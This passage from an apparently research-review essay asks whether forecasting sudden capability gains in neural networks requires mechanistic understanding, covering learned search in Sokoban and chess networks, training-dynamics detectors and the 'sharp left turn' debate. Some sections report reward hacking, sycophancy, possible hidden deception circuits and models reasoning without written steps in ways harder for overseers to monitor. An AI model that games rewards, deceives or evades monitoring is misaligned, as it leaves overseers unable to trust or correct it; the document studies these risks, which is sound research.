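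Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network an example of a mesa-optimiser. Its reward in training included a small penalty for every step, but the values in its path channels do not measure the length of a plan. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a learned search can use a criterion that differs from the reward.

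Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could guess what a plan would look like before they looked for one. The network's grids match the board, the goal is always visible, and the starting points for a forward or backward search are obvious.

### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), asked whether the network looks ahead by itself when it picks a move in a single pass. They used puzzles that the network solved correctly and that had one clearly best line of play.

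Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarise and repeat their three experiments. The third move of a puzzle is the player's second, after the opponent's reply. The experiments were:

1. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that spoiled the right answer, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. The square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
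2. They cut a single attention link that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move ends. This also had an unusually large effect.
3. They trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. In Sandmann and colleagues' repetition, its accuracy reached 90 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. The evidence that it compares alternatives is weaker, because the experiments follow the correct line and not the lines the network rejects. Bush and colleagues likewise describe the work as evidence of look-ahead that leaves open whether the network has a wider ability to plan.

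Sandmann and colleagues then found that the network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They worked out which move it would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer would have given the winning move, but the full network chose another. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the filters that gave 23,601 solved ones.

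Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The attention head that carries the information back has 4,096 links, one for each pair of squares. In 61.6 per cent of these puzzles, cutting the one important link had a larger effect than cutting all the others together. The probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

The final layers seem to override the solution because they are biased towards safe moves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and the network mostly played a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's play. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved.

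The network learns to imitate the results of the separate search program, and on forgotten puzzles that program put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move. The training objective therefore did not cause the network's preference for safety. The network probably learned this preference because it works well in ordinary games, then carried it over to positions where it doesn't.

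This means a forecaster can't predict what a network will do just by finding search in it. An alarm based on look-ahead alone would have overestimated the network's performance on these puzzles. But the internal analysis also revealed correct solutions that didn't show in the network's moves, and the network could have played them if its final layers had worked differently.

But behavioural methods could sometimes find the winning moves too. In one forgotten puzzle, the output still gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 per cent, so sampling from the output would produce it about once in 17 tries. The full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles when given enough computing power. And the solution appears in an earlier layer during a single pass through a finished network, which doesn't show whether look-ahead formed during training before the network began to play well.

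### Paths and rhymes in transformers

Language models don't plan on a board, so researchers have looked for search in simpler tasks. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a chosen node. The network works backward from the chosen node, moving up one node at each layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can trace this way. For longer paths, it works on several sections in parallel, stores the results at other token positions and joins them together.

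This network computes several steps before giving its first answer. But each node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. The network passes the tests of representation and influence but has almost no alternatives to compare.

The best-known example in a large language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it began writing the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word, it could write a line that led naturally to that word.

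The model therefore represents where a line will end before writing it, and that representation influences the words in between. Several candidates are active at once, which suggests that the model considers alternatives, but not that it works out a whole line for each and compares the results. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations apply only to the prompts studied, whereas an account based on weights covers every input.

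More general search may be hard for transformers to learn. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, in which a node can have several possible next steps. The researchers could generate unlimited training examples, and the transformers learned to search when those examples were carefully chosen. For each node, the transformers tracked the set of nodes reachable from it, and combined these sets from layer to layer.

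If combining two sets doubles the distance covered, this method can cover 64 steps in six layers, while a network that advances one step per layer covers only six. But the transformers had more trouble learning as the graphs grew, and neither making the models larger nor letting them write out their search solved the problem. These were small models trained on an artificial task, so large language models might do better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that general search will appear automatically with scale.

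### When heuristics do the work of an algorithm

A network may perform a task that seems to require an algorithm without using one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) that language models do basic arithmetic with a collection of simple rules of thumb. Individual neurons respond to certain patterns in the numbers and raise the probability of answers that fit those patterns.

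In a made-up example, a network adds 47 and 38. One group of neurons might make every answer from 80 to 89 more likely, based on the rough size of the numbers. Another might make every answer ending in 5 more likely, based on the last digits. Neither group can do the sum alone, but 85 is the only answer that both make more likely. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied used a very different method, adding numbers by rotating around a circle. The two methods might be equally accurate on familiar sums.

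The difference matters for forecasting because a collection of heuristics can grow gradually. Nikankin and colleagues also examined training checkpoints and found that heuristics were already the main source of arithmetic ability early on. If an ability develops this way, there may be no moment at which an algorithm forms, and so no single precursor to watch for. A forecaster might do just as well by tracking scores on different kinds of arithmetic problems.

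Heuristics and search can also coexist. Leela's look-ahead finds a winning sacrifice while its heuristics favour a safe move, and the final choice depends on which has more influence. A network could therefore appear to gain the ability to search when it already had it and a competing heuristic had weakened. In that case, an internal test could give very early warning. Researchers would have to follow such a network through training to find out whether this happens.

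### Did the plans come before the behaviour?

Such studies are rare. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, observes that most work on circuits examines one model, often at one checkpoint. Examining a single checkpoint can show how search works, but not whether the search developed before it showed in the model's behaviour.

Bush and colleagues examined when planning developed in their Sokoban agent. They saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of a 250-million-move training run. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to read the agent's plans and measured how well the probes worked. They also gave the agent five extra thinking steps and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve.

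Checkpoints with clearer plans generally gained more from extra time, and the agent benefited reliably only once its plans were fairly well formed. Its ability to improve a plan during the extra time emerged at about the same point as the benefit. These results support the view that the plans cause the benefit, but they do not show that the plans came first.

The behaviour needed fairly well-formed plans, which hints that the plans may have been detectable inside the network first. But Bush and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other and did not measure a lead time. They studied only one agent, fixed no threshold in advance, and had no blocked runs on which to count false alarms. Howe's experiments on induction had none of these limitations, so they could show how much warning the previous-token heads gave.

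Their method would also make an early plan hard to detect. The probes learned to predict what the agent would do, so predicting a plan that the agent ignored would have counted as an error. If the agent had started to form good plans while older habits still controlled its moves, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles, the probes might have missed those plans until they began to guide its behaviour. By then, extra thinking time would probably have started to help as well.

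A researcher could avoid this problem by examining the weights that Taufeeque and colleagues identified. Measuring how strongly those weights extend a path, or how strongly competing paths suppress each other, doesn't require considering the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues applied this analysis to finished networks. Repeating it on checkpoints from earlier in training would show whether the parts of the search procedure were in place before planning improved the agent's play.

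The benefit of extra thinking time is also an imperfect measure of planning. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) reports that this benefit emerges quickly early in training and then slowly fades on easier levels, possibly because the network learns to finish planning them in the time it normally has. If so, a forecaster who relied on this measure would wrongly conclude that the network's search was getting worse when it was improving.

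So far, researchers have seen the behaviour before finding the mechanism. Guez and colleagues noticed the benefit of thinking time about six years before Bush and colleagues found the plans behind it. Leela could already play chess well and Claude could already write rhymes when researchers examined how they did it. This is partly because few researchers would look for planning in a network that showed no sign of it. Whether learned search forms before it affects behaviour remains unknown.

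### Solving more without written steps

The question has become more pressing because frontier models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Readers can see a reasoning model search when it writes out the approaches it tries, but if it solves the same problem without writing, any search must happen inside the network.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a broader concern that overseers are losing ways to follow what models do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill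 and colleagues write in the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes are happening faster than they expected.

A rise from 6 minutes to 40 could come from much deeper learned search, or from at least three other changes.

The model might know more than the student, and better heuristics would reduce its need for search. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that don't work, while a model that recognises the right approach at once can skip them. The student's time is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the model takes.

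Each internal step might be more reliable. A modest gain on each step can greatly raise the success rate on a long problem, as it does when an answer counts only if every token is right. The network could be taking the same steps as before, without ever considering alternatives.

The model might also be able to take more steps before it answers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, which generally means passing information through some of the same layers several times. The Sokoban agent similarly runs its three layers repeatedly before each move. More passes would allow more search, but they would also help a model that simply carries out a long calculation.

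OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity after pretraining and some changes in architecture both improve reasoning without written steps. Forecasters can therefore use perplexity to extrapolate this kind of reasoning, at least while the architecture stays the same. But they can't infer from perplexity what the model is doing, because lower perplexity could come with more knowledge, more reliable steps, deeper search or all three.

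Better behavioural tests could narrow down the explanations. Building on the Sokoban corridors, researchers could invent problems with unfamiliar rules and vary the number of necessary steps separately from the number of dead ends. Unfamiliar rules would make stored knowledge less useful. If extra dead ends barely reduced a model's success rate, even when they looked promising at first, that would suggest the model was comparing alternatives. It might still have a good rule for avoiding dead ends, so researchers would need evidence from inside the model to confirm that it was searching.

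That evidence would be harder to get than it was in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues could guess that a plan would assign directions to squares, and train their probes to look for those directions. For a difficult mathematics problem, nobody knows what form an internal plan would take.

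## Can new computation be detected when nobody knows what to look for?

No method that works without a predefined target has yet given advance warning of a new ability in a language model. Several methods have found internal changes that nobody had specified beforehand, including some that did not appear in the overall loss. But researchers nearly always applied these methods to training runs that had already finished.

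Howe's forecasts of induction relied on a circuit that researchers already understood. With a new kind of computation, forecasters would have no known circuit to look for, so they would have to watch for any unusual change and then work out what it meant. This is hard even in small networks, as Howe found when a label-free probe for grokking raised false alarms on new runs.

### Grouping examples by how the network learns them

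The loss on a single token can hide a jump, just as the total loss can. To get the hundreds digit of 457 + 268, a network must add 4 and 2 and carry a 1 from the tens. If it learns to add digits and to carry at different times, the loss on that token reflects both changes.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate such changes with a method called POLCA. It divides the change in each token's loss among directions in weight space, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights at once. The method has four steps:

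1. At regular checkpoints, find the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out any already on the list.
2. Measure how far training moved the weights along each direction between one checkpoint and the next, and estimate how much that movement changed the loss on each token.
3. Add up these changes, so that every token has a separate curve for each direction. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run.
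4. For each direction, group together the tokens whose curves have a similar shape and timing.

The estimate in the second step is

change in loss ≈ g × m + ½ × h × m²

Here m is the distance moved along the direction, g is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and h is its curvature. If g = −2, m = 0.1 and h = 4, the movement lowers the loss by 0.18. If movement along a second direction raises the loss on the same token by 0.15, the token's loss falls by only 0.03 overall, although each movement has a substantial effect.

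Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not carrying. In the best group, 51 per cent of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best group found with POLCA. Chance is about 50 per cent, because about half of such additions carry at any given digit. About 36 per cent of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss, had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened out.

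They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Matching groups to parts of speech is a looser test than matching them to carrying, since common parts of speech could fill much of a group by chance.

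The carrying result is good evidence that information about the weights can reveal a skill that per-token loss obscures, but it doesn't show that POLCA can give early warning. POLCA takes its directions from checkpoints throughout the run, its third step compares the first checkpoint with the last, and a breakthrough can come before the checkpoint its direction came from. A developer could apply a version of POLCA to a run in progress, using only the directions found so far. Even then, it would detect a skill only once the skill had begun to change the loss on some tokens, though this might be well before anyone thought to test for it.

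### Following features across checkpoints

Another approach breaks activations into parts and follows the parts through training. It uses a sparse dictionary, which is a long list of directions, called features, fitted so that a sum of a few of them comes close to any given activation. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

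Barez and colleagues explain that a dictionary fitted to one checkpoint works less well on another because the network may have moved the same information to different directions. This makes it harder to interpret the results of *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), which fitted a dictionary to the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of the concepts it covered were active during the first 1,000 training steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000.

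Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features during the dip. It probably didn't forget a third of these concepts and then relearn them. Reorganisation could also explain the sharp rise. They also found a jump across model sizes, from under 5 per cent of concepts at 160 million parameters to about 95 per cent at 410 million. That comparison required rotating each smaller model's activations to match those of the 12-billion-parameter model, so the jump may partly reflect how well the rotated activations fitted a dictionary made for the larger model. The dictionary also came from the finished model, so nobody could have used it to give a warning during training.

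A crosscoder avoids some of these problems by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Each feature keeps its identity but can have a different direction and strength at each checkpoint, so researchers can see it appear, persist or fade. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to three families of models with about a billion parameters.

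In Pythia, accuracy at making verbs agree with their subjects rose from near chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Early on, the important features responded to particular fragments of words, such as "-ans" or "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, the model also had features for broader categories, including plural nouns that refer to people. Accuracy then stayed level until 286 billion tokens, but new features kept appearing and taking over parts of the task.

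This later period would be a problem for a forecaster because the features changed a great deal while the ability that Bayazit and colleagues were measuring did not. The new features might have improved an ability that was not tested, or they might have done the same thing in a different way. The researchers had also chosen which checkpoints to compare by looking for shifts in accuracy and in activations, so their method could explain a known transition but had not found one unaided.

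### A reorganisation found without labels

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a period of change without first choosing an ability to look for. It studied the readout, the last step of a language model, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score depends on how well its row matches the final activations. The paper fitted one dictionary to all the rows at 32 checkpoints, which requires the saved weights but no text.

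They then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far each feature's direction had rotated, and looked for a period when all six were high. To estimate how often such a peak would arise by chance, they shifted each measure in time by a different amount. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the peak fell between steps 512 and 1,600, or about 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. The probability of a peak this strong arising by chance was 0.5 per cent for the two smaller models and 4 per cent for the largest. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 12 per cent, too high to rule out chance.

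In further tests of what was changing, a probe could identify 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the smallest model's readout by step 1,000. At the start of training, the probe did no better than chance.

By step 512, a probe could read almost perfectly from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verbs such as "is" and "are" at chance. Its readout had not yet learned to use the information. This internal sign came before the behaviour, but He and colleagues could look for it only because they had picked subject–verb agreement as the task. The search without labels found a busy period but did not reveal which abilities would result from it.

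### Counting only what affects the output

One way to ignore irrelevant changes is to count a feature only if it affects what the model does. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much worse a model would be at choosing between two verb forms if a feature were set to zero, then compared the estimates across checkpoints. For the feature that represents plural nouns referring to people, 2 per cent of the total effect came at 1 billion tokens, 68 per cent at 4 billion and 30 per cent at 286 billion. They calculated these effects from gradients, which is quicker than removing each feature in turn but doesn't guarantee that the feature causes the behaviour.

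Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, instead test which components are enough to preserve the model's predictions when the rest are suppressed. At each layer and checkpoint, they split the activations into components and give each component a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty for keeping too many. They then put the reduced activations back into the model and compare its predictions on new text with those of the unmodified model.

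Across seven models with up to about a billion parameters, keeping a typical 6.6 per cent of the components lowered accuracy at predicting the next or missing token by only 0.8 percentage points, although the reduced activations had lost almost all resemblance to the originals. When the aim was to reproduce the activations themselves, the method kept 73 per cent of the components. Most of the variation inside these models therefore had little effect on the predictions tested, and a detector that treats all variation alike would mostly track changes that don't matter.

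Despite the paper's title, this method does not yet show when a concept first appears in a model. Bernas and colleagues did not set a threshold for when a concept counts as sufficient or follow individual components across checkpoints. The trends also differed between models. The reduced activations disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less at later checkpoints in EuroBERT-210M, which fills in missing words.

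A more basic drawback for forecasting is that any test of this kind excludes structures that don't yet affect the output, including the precursors that would give the longest warning. Such a test could still be useful for an ability whose first effects on the model's predictions are too small to show up on a benchmark.

### Spectral measures and the local learning coefficient

Spectral measures summarise the whole network's training in a few numbers. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, takes the most recent updates to the weights, usually ten in the larger models, and calculates how many distinct directions they point in. The calculation gives one large value and nine near zero if all ten updates point the same way, and ten similar values if they are unrelated and of equal size. Xu tracks the gaps between neighbouring values, on the theory that a gap opens or closes when the network starts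 to learn something new.

The gaps changed before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, compared with 1 of 24 runs without it. But weight decay could explain much of that difference. On two of the tasks, every run with weight decay grokked and no run without it did, so those results don't show whether the change is a sign of grokking or a side effect of weight decay. The gap between the second and third values also shrank in the runs that did not grok, only more gradually, so an alarm would need a threshold for the rate of shrinkage. The amount of shrinkage also varied across three runs of the bracket-matching task, where the gap had shrunk by factors of 48, 47 and 4.5 when the network generalised.

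The results for language models are less promising. In a model trained on simple children's stories, changes in loss came about five measurement windows before the matching changes in the spectral signal. In GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the signal and the loss changed at the same time. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports similar timing for the weights themselves in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. The overall pattern of the weights' singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies different inputs, stabilized just as the loss went from falling quickly to falling slowly. This may help explain why learning slows, but the slowdown is already visible in the loss curve.

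The local learning coefficient measures how much the weights can change without raising the loss, with lower values meaning more freedom. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the volume of nearby weight settings that qualify shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is the coefficient. Barez and colleagues report that the coefficient changes at the same points in training as known developments, such as the formation of particular structures in transformers. By applying it to separate attention heads in a two-layer network, researchers sorted the heads by function and found a previously undescribed circuit that handles common groups of words that need not be adjacent. They found this circuit without specifying it in advance, but the method takes a lot of compute, the version for separate heads has worked only on toy models, and nobody has used the coefficient to predict a transition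 before it happened.

### Separating a new ability from ordinary change

Even a low rate of irrelevant changes produces many false alarms when a developer watches thousands of features. Suppose a developer tracks 16,384 features, and between any two checkpoints one in a thousand changes sharply for reasons that don't matter. That gives about 16 false alarms per comparison, or about 1,600 over a hundred comparisons. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce that number, but without examples of important changes, nobody can tell how many important changes the higher threshold would miss.

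He and colleagues note that dictionaries fitted from different random starting points learn partly different features, and that choices about the data matter too. In their main dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24 per cent of features peaked early and then faded, but the share fell to 0.02 per cent when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. The timing of the reorganisation was much more stable, since 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same period and the other gave the one next to it. A developer could therefore be more confident that something changed at a certain time than that any particular feature did.

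A signal may also reflect the training recipe. He and colleagues tested this by training small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Each fourfold increase in that speed halved the number of steps before the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. Early in training, the fastest model's loss was 1.20 nats below the standard model's, which could be mistaken for a breakthrough. By the end, all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other. Xu's results also depended on the recipe. The main gap in GPT-2's updates moved when the training text switched from one web collection to another, and in the model trained on stories, the gap's position depended on the optimiser.

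New data can bring new abilities, so a developer who ignored alarms near a planned change could miss them. The developer could instead continue training from the same checkpoint along two short branches, one with the change and one without. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment. If the alarm goes off only in the branch with the change, the change caused it, but the developer would still have to find out whether the change brought a new ability.

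Forking also partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. Howe could train dozens of small networks, but a frontier developer typically has one very large run. Four extra branches, each 1 per cent as long as the full run, would add about 4 per cent to the compute it uses. The developer could use them to check whether a signal recurs when the order of the training data changes, but they would be too short to show whether an ability follows much later. Repeating runs on smaller models takes less compute, but a threshold tuned on them may not suit the large one.

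The published results also leave a wide gap in scale. The clearest recovery of a hidden skill was in a network with 9 million parameters. Crosscoders on activations have worked at a billion parameters, but Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU to compare three checkpoints at a single layer, and they expect difficulties beyond 7 billion. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues think that larger models may require a way of choosing directions that uses less compute. The analysis of the readout reached 7 billion parameters, partly because it uses only weights. Pythia-12B is the largest network in any of these studies, but the work on it was retrospective, starting from the finished model.

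### Telling evaluators where to look

Supporters of this approach can reply that an anomaly detector, which flags unusual changes without explaining them, only has to help evaluators decide where to look, not predict an ability. A false alarm would then take up some testing time rather than halt a training run, so developers could tolerate many of them. Behavioural forecasting methods need someone to name a task first, and a flagged change could suggest one. Evaluators could then count rare successes on that task, fine-tune a copy of the model on it, or check for learned search by testing whether the model compares alternatives.

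How well this works depends on what the detector provides. POLCA gives evaluators a group of examples that the network seems to be learning together, and a dictionary gives them the texts that most activate a new feature. Either is a concrete starting point for choosing tests. A spectral measure gives only the time of a possible change, which might justify running more tests that week but doesn't help choose them.

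The detector would also have to beat methods of finding candidates that need less compute, such as grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves. POLCA clearly did so for carrying, but the researchers already knew that carrying was a skill and had labelled the tokens that needed it, so they could recognise the right group. With an unfamiliar skill, evaluators would have only the examples and might not see what they had in common. Bayazit and colleagues found that features from early checkpoints were often hard to interpret, and they warn that some concepts a model uses may have no description in human language.

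A new computation might not produce a new feature. A network that began to search could represent the same positions and moves as before and differ only in how it combined them. A dictionary of its features could then look much the same, even though the connections between them had changed. Bayazit and colleagues suggest extending their method from single features to circuits, which would make such a change easier to find. But circuits are harder to trace than features, and evaluators would have to trace them during the training run.

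## What evidence would show that mechanistic understanding is needed?

The best evidence would come from a contest to predict breaks that nobody has seen before, with some forecasters who understand the network's mechanism and some who don't. Howe's experiments on induction come closest to this, but they covered an ability that researchers already understood and only two simple behavioural rules. Researchers who call for mechanistic understanding also mean different things by it, and some of their claims aren't about forecasting.

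### Recognising a new ability and predicting one

Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, takes the strongest position. He argues that a new capability is a change in what a network has learned to compute, so some metrics will jump without one and others will stay smooth when one appears. In his view, the only real way to tell whether a network has gained a new capability is to look "under the hood" of the network.

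This is a claim about recognising a new capability. Someone could accept it and still forecast, without looking inside, when a model will start solving a certain kind of problem. Gokhale's own theory provides one such forecast. He pictures training as movement around a graph in which each node is an algorithm that the network could use. More training data adds connections between nodes, and a network can grok only if there is a path from memorising to an algorithm that generalises. This requires a minimum number of training examples, D_c. With D examples, the time to generalise is proportional to

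1/(D − D_c)

Suppose a network takes 10,000 steps to generalise with 2,000 examples and 5,000 steps with 3,000. Then D_c is 1,000, and a network with 1,500 examples should take 20,000 steps. The forecaster needs two finished runs and doesn't have to know which algorithm the network uses.

Forecasting across model sizes looks harder under this theory. Adding parameters adds nodes to the graph, so a larger network can use algorithms that a smaller one cannot express. If that is right, even a perfect examination of the smaller network would not reveal those algorithms.

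In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is difficult, and "arguably impossible", without understanding its internals. They are more cautious about forecasting when capabilities will appear. They think a better understanding of training could improve these forecasts, but researchers would first have to describe how mechanisms change throughout learning, not just finished networks in more detail. They also point out that most current work explains a single prediction, while many capabilities involve a long sequence of steps.

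In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) suggest using interpretability to find progress measures, but warn that suitable ones may not exist for every capability. Forecasters would also have to identify the measure beforehand and check that it tracks the capability. The paper also calls for finer behavioural measures that can detect abilities before they mature. If a capability combines simpler skills that improve predictably, forecasters could also predict it from those skills. However, nobody has an accurate list of the component skills for many important capabilities.

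### Could anyone see a sharp left turn coming?

The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In 2022, alignment researchers debated whether behavioural measurements could warn of one. The optimists pointed to seven BIG-Bench tasks on which scores rose sharply at a certain model size, even though the probability that models gave to the correct answers had been rising smoothly before then. They proposed tracking the probability of deceptive or power-seeking answers in the same way, which might show whether such behaviour was coming, but not when.

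Critics asked which point on each smooth curve a forecaster should have recognized as a sign that the score was about to jump. The optimists had not shown the curves for tasks whose scores stayed flat. If those curves were equally smooth, a forecaster could not have used the curves to tell which scores were about to jump.

A rising probability can also be misleading. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and separated only when training used more than about 10^22 arithmetic operations. Similarly, the probability of a coherent deceptive answer could rise just because models get better at writing coherent answers of every kind. Forecasters would have to compare it with the probability of equally coherent honest answers.

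Some critics also doubted that a radically new ability would have a measurable probability before it appeared. Someone who measured how often chimpanzees come up with algebra would get a figure close to zero, even though a closely related species invented it.

The optimists replied that deception should emerge more gradually than a simple skill, because it draws on many smaller abilities and a combination of many changes tends to be smoother than any one of them. This is plausible if the smaller abilities develop independently. But if they all depend on one missing part, such as the ability to compare plans, they could all improve together once that part forms.

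Participants in the debate also proposed a good test, in which someone who had not seen the large models' scores would try to predict them from the small models' outputs. Snell and colleagues later ran a similar test of their fine-tuning method, but only on a few tasks they had chosen in advance.

### Testing the argument for necessity

The case that forecasters need mechanistic understanding rests on four premises:

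1. Some important breaks leave no usable sign in behaviour beforehand, even in models that researchers sample heavily or fine-tune.
2. The training recipe, meaning the data, settings and computing power, doesn't reveal these breaks either.
3. Something inside the network changes early enough to serve as a warning.
4. Only someone who understands that change can tell it apart from the many changes that lead nowhere.

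If all four premises are true, forecasters can anticipate these breaks only by understanding the network. The third premise is essential because without an early internal change, no method, including understanding the network, would give a warning.

It is hard to show that models' behaviour gives no sign of a coming break, because a negative result depends on how researchers prompt the models. On Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, Google's PaLM models scored about 50 per cent at every size with an ordinary prompt. When researchers prompted the models to write out their reasoning, scores rose from about 45 to almost 100 per cent as the models grew.

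Even so, a smooth measure does not by itself provide a forecast. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei reported no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and his co-authors had not explained how to predict which metrics would jump, or when. Later methods have partly answered this objection for tasks that someone has already identified. For other tasks, there may be signs in models' behaviour that nobody has thought to measure, and that gap in measurement would not show that forecasters have to examine the models' internals.

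At least one break can be predicted from the training recipe, since batch size and context size predict when induction heads will form. The recipe is less useful when runs that share it turn out differently. Barez and colleagues describe research in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages across random seeds, but a few runs differed substantially. A developer with only one large run can't know in advance whether it will be one of the exceptions.

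Early internal changes do exist in some cases, such as previous-token heads and the recall circuits that form while a model's loss is flat. Nobody has shown such a change for learned search. Such a change also could not have helped predict a break that began when a company adopted a new training method, as in 2024, unless the existing networks already contained some sign of how well the method would work.

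There is evidence for and against the claim that a warning requires understanding. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Software can extract them from a written description of the trait. During fine-tuning, movement along one of these directions correlated strongly with changes in the trait, and researchers did not need to know the circuit responsible. They also describe a statistical predictor of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while the quality of its work falls. The predictor uses general measurements of training, including the diversity of the model's outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rate the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time.

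These examples show that a useful warning doesn't always require a mechanistic account, though they concern traits and misbehaviour rather than breaks in capability. Howe's grokking forecasts are some of the best evidence that mechanistic understanding makes a warning more dependable, because they held up better under altered training when they drew on knowledge of the mechanism.

Barez and colleagues also suggest a different reason to study a model's internals, which is that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A forecaster who wants to rule out a dangerous capability might therefore need mechanistic evidence, but that evidence would have to cover nearly all of the network. In their hypothetical example, researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, but there could still be one in the other 70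 per cent.

### What different results would mean

A behavioural forecast could refute the strong claim only if it predicted an unfamiliar kind of break, because a method tuned on many earlier examples of a break may be fitted only to when that break usually occurs.

An internal measure that beat the best behavioural method would support only the weaker claim, since someone might devise a better behavioural method the following year. To show whether understanding made the difference, a fair contest should include general internal measures as a separate entry:

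| Result of the contest | Strong claim: no forecast without understanding | Weaker claim: understanding improves forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural method does at least as well as the mechanistic one | Refuted for this kind of break | Not supported |
| Behavioural method works, but the mechanistic one beats every rival | Refuted for this kind of break | Supported |
| General internal measure does as well as the mechanistic one | Refuted if the general measure gives dependable warning | Not supported, although looking inside may still help |
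| Only the mechanistic method gives dependable warning | Survives, but not proved | Strongly supported |
| No method gives dependable warning | Untested, since there was no successful forecast | Not supported |

Researchers could get closer to proving the strong claim with pairs of checkpoints that they cannot distinguish with any known behavioural test, even after brief fine-tuning. In each pair, only one checkpoint would acquire the ability under the same further training. If researchers could reliably predict which one using a mechanistic measure, but not using general internal measures, that would be strong evidence that forecasters needed to understand the mechanism.

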